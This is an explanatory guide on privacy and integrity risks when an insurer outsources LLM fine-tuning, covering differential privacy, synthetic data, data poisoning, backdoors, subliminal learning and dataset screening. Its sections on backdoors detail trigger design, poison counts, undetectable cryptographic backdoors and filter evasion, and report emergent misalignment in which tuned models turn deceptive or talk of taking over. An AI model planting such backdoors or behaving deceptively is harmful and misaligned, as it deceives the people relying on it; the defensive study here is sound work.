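### What differential privacy promises

Let D be the insurer's dataset, D′ the same dataset without one record, and M a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

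Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

For example, S could be the set of models that complete "the farrier had an operation on his" with "knee". Suppose 1% of models trained without the farrier's conversation would do so. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, at most about 2.7% of models trained with the conversation would.

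The small number δ (delta) allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A common choice is 10⁻⁵. With 2,000 conversations, such a procedure would then publish 0.02 records on average.

Epsilon also limits what an observer can learn about whether someone was in the dataset. Seeing the model can multiply the observer's odds that the person was included by at most e^ε. An observer who starts at even odds can therefore reach a confidence of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

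| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less. Still, a provider that advertises "differentially private" training at ε = 8 is offering a very weak formal guarantee.

The definition protects individuals but still allows the model to learn general patterns, such as that farriers need a long time off after a knee operation. That conclusion applies to the farrier whether or not the farrier's conversation was in the file.

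### When one policyholder has 40 records

The definition above covers the removal of one record, but a policyholder with a chronic illness may have had 40 conversations with the insurer. Removing all of them raises the limit to e^(40ε). At ε = 1 this is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and an observer could go from even odds to practical certainty. The standard bound also multiplies δ by 40e³⁹. With δ = 10⁻⁵ the result is far above 1, which leaves no guarantee.

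To give this policyholder a true ε of 1, the insurer would need an ε of 0.025 for each record, and the noise would probably ruin the model. It is much easier to limit how many records each person contributes. With 20,000 conversations to choose from, the insurer can probably take one per policyholder. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) stress in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that a guarantee means little until one knows what unit it protects, such as a record or a person.

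People also appear in other people's records. A differential privacy guarantee defined per claimant gives almost no protection to a surgeon whose name appears in 200 claimants' conversations, so such names still need to be masked.

### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, set out the usual version:

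1. The program picks a random batch of records, say 64.
2. It calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each record. This is a list of numbers showing how to adjust each trainable weight to make that record's reply more likely. Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C by dividing it by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). If C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. No record can now move the model further than any other is allowed to, however unusual it is.
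4. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to each number in the total, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. It then divides by 64 and adjusts the weights.
5. An accounting program works out how much privacy each step has used and keeps a running total. Training stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

The noise added at each step can be larger than the sum of the gradients. A LoRA adapter for a single matrix can have 65,536 trainable weights. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise then has a length of about √65,536 = 256, while the sum of 64 clipped gradients has a length of at most 64. Training still works because the noise points in a new direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the gradients keep pointing roughly the same way. Training fewer weights reduces the noise but also limits how much the model can learn.

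The simplest way to calculate the total privacy loss is to add up the ε of each training step, so a thousand steps at ε = 0.01 would come to 10. A tighter formula brings this to about 1.6 if one accepts a δ of 10⁻⁵, and current software uses still more precise methods. Any later training run on the same records adds to the total, so an insurer that tunes twice at ε = 1 has a total ε of up to 2. Nothing that anyone does with the finished model can increase ε unless they use the records again.

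A larger dataset needs less noise for the same ε, because each conversation is less likely to be in a given batch. With batches of 64, the chance is 3.2% for a dataset of 2,000 conversations and 0.32% for one of 20,000. Using more data conflicts with the advice to send the provider as few conversations as possible, unless the insurer runs the differentially private step on its own machines.

### What the noise achieves and what it costs

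Noor and colleagues repeated their extraction attack on models trained with DP-SGD at ε = 5. They recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts across all four models and up to 50 repeats. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. It delayed extraction from LLaMA-3.2-1B, but at 50 repeats the attack recovered every detail. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping made the result at 50 repeats worse.

Membership inference is harder to stop. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) scores attacks by how often they rank a text from the tuning data above one that was not in it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The strongest attack averaged 0.98 to 1.00 without differential privacy and 0.73 to 0.78 at ε = 8. It did better when the tuning data resembled the base model's original training data.

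That attack requires the attacker to train a comparison model on other records from the same source, which few outsiders could do with insurance claims. A simpler attack, which uses only the public base model for comparison, averaged 0.51 to 0.55 at ε = 8.

Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1, but their evidence at that level is hard to interpret. The strong attack had average scores of 0.61 to 0.64 at ε = 0.1, although differential privacy should, by definition, keep any attack below about 0.55. Part of the score probably comes from chance, or from differences between the two groups of texts that have nothing to do with training.

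The cost in accuracy varies enormously. Noor and colleagues tested their models on sorting news by topic and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, ε = 5 | Sentence pairs, ordinary training | Sentence pairs, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
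| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's score was no better than guessing. These figures probably overstate how much performance is lost to private training, because the researchers used the same learning rate and batch size for private and ordinary training to make the comparison fair. According to Szep and colleagues, private training often needs larger batches, higher learning rates and more time, and results can still differ a lot between runs.

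DP-SelFT improves results by choosing which layers of the model to train. It tests the candidates on synthetic data, under the most damaging noise of the expected strength. With the text classifier RoBERTa-Large and only 1,024 training records, it reached 77.0% on the sentence task at ε = 1, and 80.5% at ε = 5 when combined with LoRA. Averaged over four classification tasks, it beat the best existing private method by about one percentage point at each of three privacy settings. Moving from ε = 1 to ε = 10 raised the average only from 74.5% to 76.7%, so a customer using this model would gain little by accepting weak privacy.

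The insurer's model has to write, and differential privacy seems to cause a moderate loss of accuracy on writing tasks. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-2 on 2,000 chat logs and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 51.0% with ordinary training and 47.1% at ε = 1. On 700 meeting transcripts it fell from 47.0% to 42.1%, while on medical abstracts and news articles the private models did slightly better than the ordinary ones.

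Training with differential privacy can also affect whether the model counts as personal data. In December 2024, the EDPB issued an opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract data about the people in the training set or obtain it through ordinary queries, even by accident. Regulators judge this case by case, and the opinion lists differential privacy and the results of testing the model against attacks among the things they may consider. An insurer that tunes without differential privacy and never tests for extraction should assume that its adapter and every checkpoint are personal data.

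### Why it matters who adds the noise

When the provider runs DP-SGD, the noise protects claimants from anyone who uses or steals the finished model. It doesn't protect them from the provider because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the data's owner still has to hand over the raw records for training. The guarantee covers the checkpoints as well as the finished adapter, because the privacy loss is calculated as if someone sees every update. It doesn't cover the uploaded file, the token archive or the labelling firm's batch, so an intruder who copies the dataset, as happened at Fireworks, gets everything in it.

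The insurer also has to trust the provider to add the noise. Leaving it out would make the model more accurate, so the insurer would probably be pleased with the result.

Many customers can't use differential privacy because, as Marek and colleagues note, the tuning services for closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini don't offer it. The insurer would have to use an open model and either hire a provider that can run DP-SGD or run it in-house. Running DP-SGD inside a trusted execution environment would protect the data from both the provider and the model's users, as long as the hardware was secure. Sha and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the private data never leaves its owner.

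### Generating private synthetic records first

If the insurer applies differential privacy before sending anything to the provider, ε limits what the provider can learn about any individual, as it does for any other observer. The guarantee holds even if the provider keeps, copies or loses the synthetic file, and it also covers any model the provider trains on that file. Differential privacy protects only people, so it doesn't keep the insurer's business methods secret.

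One way to produce such records is to tune a small model in-house with DP-SGD and have it write new conversations. Ponomareva and colleagues say this gives the best synthetic text, given enough data and computing power. This method makes sense mainly when the insurer can train a small generator itself but wants the provider to tune a much larger model.

DP-RFT, the method of Xu and colleagues, needs less equipment on the customer's side, because the model that writes the text never sees a real record. In the insurer's case it would work like this:

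1. A language model, which could run on the provider's machines, writes a batch of invented claims conversations from general instructions.
2. The insurer's computer turns each invented conversation and each real one into a vector and measures how similar they are. It caps each similarity score, adds up the scores for each invented conversation, adds noise, and sends back only the noisy average.
3. The model adjusts its weights to write conversations that score higher. A separate check gives no credit to text that ignores the instructions, since a model can otherwise raise its score with text that is similar but useless.
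4. After 100 to 200 rounds, the model writes the final dataset.

Xu and colleagues then tuned GPT-2 on the synthetic text and tested it on real text. These are the next-token accuracies at ε = 1:

| Type of text | Synthetic, from prompting an untuned model | Synthetic, from DP-RFT | Real records, trained with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 33.0% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Medical abstracts | 33.0% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
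| Meeting transcripts | 24.0% | 33.4% | 42.1% |
| News articles | 33.5% | 33.9% | 39.3% |

For the insurer, the nine-point gap between synthetic and real records on meeting transcripts may be a better guide than the gap of about two points on chat logs. The chat logs look most like the insurer's data, but a language model wrote half of each chat, and another model can easily imitate that style. The insurer's data comes from claimants and claims handlers, who don't write that way.

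In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turn private records into vectors, group similar ones, and calculate a noisy centre for each group. Only the centres leave the private environment. A diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over several rounds, then writes texts whose vectors lie close to those centres.

At ε = 1, a small model trained on 2,000 of these synthetic medical abstracts predicted 32.7% of tokens correctly, compared with 34.6% after training on the real collection. The method did much worse when the text had to match a label. A classifier trained on synthetic reviews of research papers had to predict which of five scores the reviewer had given. Its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights each score equally, was between 25% and 29%, while random guessing would get at most 20%.

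This should worry the insurer, because its synthetic conversations might sound right but contain wrong decisions, such as starting payments on the 14th day when the policy specifies the 29th. Staff would have to check the replies against the policy or have them rewritten. The insurer can also test the file at little expense by tuning two small models in-house, one on synthetic conversations and one on real ones, and comparing them on real conversations it has set aside.

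### Synthetic records that copy their sources

Many companies offer synthetic data without differential privacy, and such data can still reveal information about real people. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that it can't a common and dangerous misconception. That belief is true only of records that aren't based on real ones, such as conversations that a writer or a language model invents from the policy booklet. If the insurer instead gives a model the farrier's conversation and asks for ten more like it, all ten may feature a farrier with a bad knee.

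*The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes a table of personal data in which one person had the rare value "Holland-Netherlands" for native country. The researchers trained some generators with that person's record and some without it. Those trained with it produced the value in 92% of cases and the others never did, so anyone who saw the value in the synthetic table could conclude that the person was in the original.

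A common safety check, which measures the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one, missed this. It gives every column equal weight, so one revealing value hardly changes the distance. The check can find some problems, since *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) found that high-quality synthetic records often lie very close to real ones. Generators designed for privacy kept a greater distance, but their records were somewhat less realistic. However, *PRIVET* (2025), which offers a more sensitive test for near-copies, warns that finding none "is not a certificate of privacy".

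Synthetic text can also leak information about the training data without copying phrases from it. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) planted invented records, known as canaries, in a generator's training data. Sequences of four or more tokens from a canary hardly ever appeared in the synthetic text. An attack could still often identify which canaries had been used in training, apparently from slight changes in which words occurred next to each other.

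*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test that the insurer could run before releasing a synthetic file. The insurer would write two sets of invented conversations in the same style and add only one to the generator's training data. After generating the synthetic file, it would tune a second model on that file and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the added set than to the other. Because the second model learns from the whole file, it can pick up traces too faint to see in any single conversation. If the added set does get a higher probability, the insurer should not send the file. If it doesn't, a stronger attack might still succeed, so the insurer should run the test in addition to using differential privacy.

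## Backdoors and injected bias

The tuned model may treat claims in ways the insurer never intended, even if nobody reads the insurer's conversations or learns anything about a claimant. One cause is poisoning, in which someone adds or alters training records so that the model learns such behaviour. A dishonest provider can also interfere with the training itself.

Either method can plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input. Suppose the insurer's model handles claims correctly but recommends payment for any claim that contains the words "as the heron flies". Those words are the trigger. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, express the attacker's aims as two conditions on the finished model f:

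f(x) ≈ y and f(T(x)) = y*

Here x is an ordinary input, y is the right answer, T adds the trigger, and y* is the answer the attacker wants. A trigger can be something other than a phrase, such as the input's length. Wen and colleagues used as few as 90 poisoned records to make models misbehave whenever the input passed a certain length. A long conversation can reach that length without anyone typing anything odd, so an innocent claimant could set off the backdoor.

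Injected bias is a deliberately planted tendency to favour or disfavour a group, product or view, and it needs no trigger. For example, the model might reject 13% of claims from one region and 10% of similar claims from everywhere else.

The backdoor changes the outcome of very few claims, and an ordinary set of test claims won't contain the phrase that triggers it. The regional bias affects ordinary claims, so it shows up in testing, but only as a small difference. By the usual statistical standards, the insurer would need about 1,800 claims from each group to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 13%.

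### Faults that nobody planted

A tuned model can also make ordinary errors when everyone involved is honest, such as miscalculating payment dates because the file contained few examples of them.

The model may also inherit a bias from the insurer's own staff. If they were harsher on one region for years, the model will probably copy them, and its replies could look identical to those of a model with an injected bias. To tell the two apart, the insurer can check the original conversations in its claims system. The bias is inherited if the regional difference is already there, but if it appears only in the file the labelling firm returned, someone may have added it.

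Tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites research in which tuning on seemingly innocuous data removed a model's safeguards, and Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 6.51% increase in harmful responses after benign tuning. An insurer that suspects sabotage should compare its model with one tuned on records it trusts, because a comparison with the untuned base model would not separate sabotage from the effect of benign tuning.

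### How few records are enough

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how outsourced training can introduce a backdoor. In its scenario, a user pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts the result if it scores well on images the trainer has never seen. Gu and colleagues trained a detector for American road signs that lost less than 1% of its accuracy on normal images but mistook a stop sign with a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, for a speed limit sign. The user's test couldn't reveal the backdoor because no test image had the sticker. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the detector on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

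The trainer in that scenario could change anything. Someone who only contributes records has less power, and earlier researchers studying pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns language, assumed that such a person would need to control a certain percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, showed that the number of poisoned documents matters more. The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger came before gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents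 made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The insurer isn't pretraining a model, so the same paper's fine-tuning experiments are a better guide than the figure of 250, which doesn't apply directly. Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference. They also used OpenAI's tuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German after a trigger. At all three dataset sizes they tried, 50 to 90 poisoned records were enough to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time.

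For the Llama experiments, they fitted a formula for the trigger's success rate s:

s = 0.86 / nᵏ, where k = 0.86^β

Here n is the number of records and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a 70% success rate, an attacker would need about 24 poisoned records in a dataset of 2,000 and about 26 in one of 20,000. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit the results equally well, but the weak effect of dataset size is clear from the experiments themselves.

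Suppose a worker at the labelling firm alters 100 of the insurer's 20,000 conversations, or 0.5%. If the insurer's case resembles these experiments, the backdoor would probably work, and adding thousands of clean conversations wouldn't prevent it. Fine-tuning on only 2,000 conversations chosen at random would help much more, because on average only 10 of them would be altered. The formula then gives the backdoor a success rate of about 16%. Choosing the 2,000 best-looking conversations would be less safe, since the attacker could make the altered ones look good.

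Other differences make the insurer's risk harder to estimate:

- The attackers in these experiments wrote both the request and the reply. A claimant can repeat an odd phrase but doesn't write the claims handler's answer, so a labelling worker is in a much stronger position. Taking one conversation per policyholder, which also helps with differential privacy, limits what any one claimant can contribute.
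- Training settings matter. In one set of tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned records needed rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, fell to a sixteenth of its highest value.
- The planted behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated ones need more records.
- Later training can weaken a backdoor. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the switch to German, but the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and the insurer wouldn't.

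Research on other kinds of poisoning gives mixed results on whether the number or the percentage of poisoned records matters. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned records made models reproduce training data about equally often whether the dataset had 2,500 records or 10,000. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which planted a tendency to mention Catholicism, the percentage mattered. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records was as effective as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned.

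If injected bias generally depends on the percentage of poisoned data, a larger clean dataset would offer some protection, though the percentage needed can be small. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that poisoned 1% of the data to make a medical chatbot refuse healthcare questions from one racial group. This produced a 23% gap in how the chatbot treated different groups. A similar attack on a system that selects CVs produced a 27% gap against graduates of one university. For the insurer, 1% would be 200 of its 20,000 conversations.

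### Harmless-looking data can still change a model

It is tempting to conclude that a dataset is safe if someone has read every record and found nothing wrong. Research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, shows why this is unreliable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats.
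2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They tune a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it often answers that it loves cats.

The lists contain nothing about cats that a person could notice. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier research found that the effect depends mostly on a few places where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Excluding those places from training removed most of the effect.

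The effect is much stronger when the teacher and the student share a base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million lists. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists named cats in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

The effect is also fragile. In one test by Nief and colleagues, an untuned model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After LoRA tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test left them out. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, so Nief and colleagues attributed it to LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since reported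 the effect with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The insurer plans to use LoRA in any case.

Traits more harmful to the insurer than a love of cats can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number lists. The lists contained neither names nor French, yet the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which an ordinary text file doesn't include. A version that used only the numbers needed 4.5 million lists.

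Injected bias can also spread through text with no visible connection to it. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher model's safety training and gave it a stereotype as fact, such as that men are better leaders. The teacher then wrote stories and code, and filters removed anything that mentioned the stereotyped group, even indirectly. The researchers tuned student models on what was left and asked them questions whose right answer was "unknown", such as who would make a more effective leader.

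Cho and colleagues scored each model by multiplying its tendency to choose the stereotype by its share of wrong answers, on a scale up to 100. After training on at most 3,700 stories, the average score rose by 25.2 points for a Llama model, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. Training on code had a smaller effect, raising the scores by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because they compare the highest score from any epoch with an untuned model's score.

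The insurer's staff wrote its original replies, so those carry no such signal. The risk arises if a labelling firm uses a model to rewrite them, or if the insurer replaces its conversations with synthetic ones. In either case, the insurer should find out which model wrote the text and preferably tune a model from a different family. This reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites evidence that natural language carries traits between families better than numbers do.

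Testing a suspicious batch of records separately can also miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tuned a model on 5,000 number lists from a teacher model instructed to answer in German. The prompt for every list contained the name Michael. The tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists whose prompts contained other names or none, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

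Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean records provide a contrast. If every record contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, the model has no way to learn which of them goes with German. Once it has also trained on lists without the name, it can link German to the name. They found the same effect with bird names and images. A batch from a labelling firm might therefore seem harmless when the insurer tunes a trial model on it alone, but still plant a backdoor when it is part of the full dataset.

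### When narrow tuning changes everything else

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then talked about harming people and taking over the world when asked unrelated questions, but a model tuned on secure code did not. They called this emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

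Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deceptive answers rose by 23.1 percentage points. They also tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, training each on 5,400 pieces of code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect in both of their runs. The effect usually appeared after the model had almost finished learning the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

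Later findings don't all agree. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen datasets and found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size, though deception increased fairly consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that changing the length of the training answers without changing their meaning could determine whether a misaligned model recovered. It concludes that earlier demonstrations may have overstated how robust the effect is.

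For the insurer, the most plausible cause would be a file full of conversations in which staff stalled or misled claimants. A model tuned on them might become deceptive about other things. The insurer's model has only 8 billion weights, which probably lowers the risk. In a study of medical tuning that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, misalignment was between 0% and 9% in a model of that size and about 42% in one with 32 billion. This can happen by accident, but someone who wanted to damage the model could do so with records that are bad in only one narrow way.

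### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a customer could always find a backdoor with enough testing. They imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their applications so that the bank always approves them.

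Their first proof concerns a customer that can test the model's answers:

1. The company controls the finished model and can add components to it.
2. One-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.
3. If they exist, so do digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.
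4. The company adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the component overrides the model's answer.
5. To find any input on which this model differs from an honest one, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible.

Therefore, no efficient test of the model's answers can find the backdoor. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the extra component, because this construction is not designed to hide it.

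The second proof covers a customer that can read all the weights and the training data, but its assumptions are more restrictive. The model is a classifier with a single hidden layer of random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company uses exactly the algorithm and data that the customer specified, but chooses the random weights. The proof also assumes, as post-quantum cryptography does, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The company can then choose weights that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, but that contain a secret pattern which reverses the model's answer when added to an input.

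Unlike this classifier, a language model has dozens of trained layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a hidden backdoor would survive further training. The signature backdoor would survive it, because they show how to build a network that ordinary training methods can't change.

The first proof is more general, and nothing in it suggests that large models are exempt. The insurer has some protection if it accepts only a small LoRA adapter of an agreed shape and runs it on its own copy of the base model, since this probably leaves too little room for a signature checker. Both proofs show that a clean test result can't rule out a backdoor when the company that trained the model is dishonest, but neither implies that real backdoors are usually undetectable.

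### What a contributor can do and what a provider can do

Someone who only supplies bad records can't hide a backdoor this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can teach a model the rule for recognising a trigger only through labelled examples. If the model learns the rule, a defender with the same number of examples could learn it too by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model, so the backdoor won't work.

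Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The result gives limited reassurance because the defender needs the model's weights and inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The insurer has no such labelled inputs before an attack, and a customer with only a model ID also lacks the weights.

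| | Contributor of bad records | Dishonest provider |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Adds or alters only the records it handles | Adds, alters or drops any record |
| Training settings | Has to guess them | Chooses the learning rate, the order of the records and the random numbers |
| Weights | Has no access | Edits them directly or returns a different model |
| Evidence left behind | The bad records stay in the customer's dataset | The customer's dataset may be perfectly clean |
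| Best possible concealment | Records that look harmless, and a trigger nobody thinks to try | In principle, a backdoor that no efficient test can find |

The insurer keeps its own copy of the dataset, so it can search for a contributor's records before training and trace them afterwards. Records that a provider adds during training never appear in that copy, so the insurer can't find them by checking it. A labelling firm can normally do only what a contributor can. If the insurer hires one company both to label the conversations and to train the model, that company can slant both the replies and the training. Nobody independent will have seen the file between the two stages.

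## Checking the dataset before training

Anyone who edits the file after the insurer checks it for bad records can undo that check, so the order of checking and editing matters.

### From the claims system to a signed file

1. Record origins. The insurer gives each conversation a random ID and keeps a separate log of where it came from, who wrote the reply and who has changed it since. If one conversation turns out to be altered, the insurer can pull out every other one that the same person handled. The log also shows when one policyholder has supplied 40 conversations. It should stay in-house, because it links the records to people.
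2. Restrict editing. Each labelling worker can open only their own batch and change only the replies. A worker then can't type "as the heron flies" into a claimant's message, though they could still pick something claimants already write, such as the name of a town, as the trigger.
3. Review changes. Software compares the returned file line by line with the version the insurer sent out, and a second person approves each difference. Any change to a claimant's message is a reason to stop. Software can also check the decision and the amount in each reply against the claims system, which would catch a reply that pays a claim the insurer refused. It wouldn't catch a colder tone towards one region.
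4. Remove duplicates. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near copies, software splits each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs that two texts share by the number that appear in either. A result close to 1 suggests that one is an edited copy of the other. This would catch a claimant who sends the same message 50 times with small changes. The insurer should compare only the claimants' messages, because claims handlers reuse standard paragraphs and many honest replies would match.
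5. Screen. Software and people look for anything suspicious that remains. The scan for passwords also has to be finished by now, because deleting one later would change the file.
6. Freeze and hash. Nobody edits the file from now on. The insurer calculates a hash of the whole file and one of each conversation. If a thief with access to the storage changes a single payment date, the file's hash no longer matches, and the individual hashes show which conversation changed.
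7. Sign. Someone who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. A named employee therefore signs the hash with a private key kept somewhere else, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

If someone finds a mistake after step 7, the insurer should return to step 3 and issue a new version with its own hash. Whether the provider trains on the signed version is a separate problem.

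Step 3 is probably the most valuable. Research on screening usually assumes the defender has only the suspect file, but the insurer also has a trusted copy of what its staff and claimants wrote.

### What official guidance recommends

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They published it in May 2025, and it recommends most of these steps in a stricter form:

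- Provenance: log the path that data takes, in a signed database that only allows additions, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed.
- Signatures: sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision, using methods that resist quantum computers.
- Integrity: check hashes after storage and transfer. Check the database's certificate before each training run, and if it fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.
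- Poisoned data: run anomaly detection, filter the data before every round of fine-tuning, remove near-duplicates, and consider making suppliers certify that their data contains no known compromises.

For a file of 2,000 conversations, ordinary version-control software with signed changes can do most of the record-keeping.

The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned records, so that the model "forgets" them. This advice now looks less convincing, because Souly and colleagues found five months later that extra clean data did little to weaken a backdoor, though it may still help against injected bias. The agencies also acknowledge that subtle malicious edits can look valid to human reviewers.

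Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), followed in October 2025 with guidance on AI supply chains, which also covers customers that outsource everything except the training data. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the version that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre released in March 2026, has the backing of agencies in eight countries. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until it has passed automated tests, and the insurer should do the same with anything a labelling firm returns. It also warns that a hash shows only that the data matches what its source released, so the hash will still match if a worker alters a reply before the labelling firm hashes its file.

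The same guidance suggests training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. Clarke and colleagues found that a bad batch can look harmless on its own, so the insurer should instead retrain with one worker's batch left out at a time and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This takes one training run per worker, so it makes most sense once the insurer suspects someone.

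### Screening with software

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds hard to predict. If the model gives the n tokens of a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity is 1 for perfectly predictable text and rises as the text becomes less predictable. Filtering out high-perplexity records is suited to catching gibberish and rare trigger words. But a poisoner can have a language model write the bad records, and these are often more predictable than what people type. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, inserted advertisements into summaries of product reviews. The biased replies had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for clean records. On the insurer's file, such a filter would mostly flag genuine claims with spelling mistakes.

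A high-loss filter removes the records that a model still predicts badly after some training, on the theory that poisoned records take longer to learn. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, the filter did no better than deleting records at random. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned records had lower losses than almost all the clean ones. Removing the lowest-loss records instead would have worked there, but a defender can't know in advance whether poisoned records will have high or low losses.

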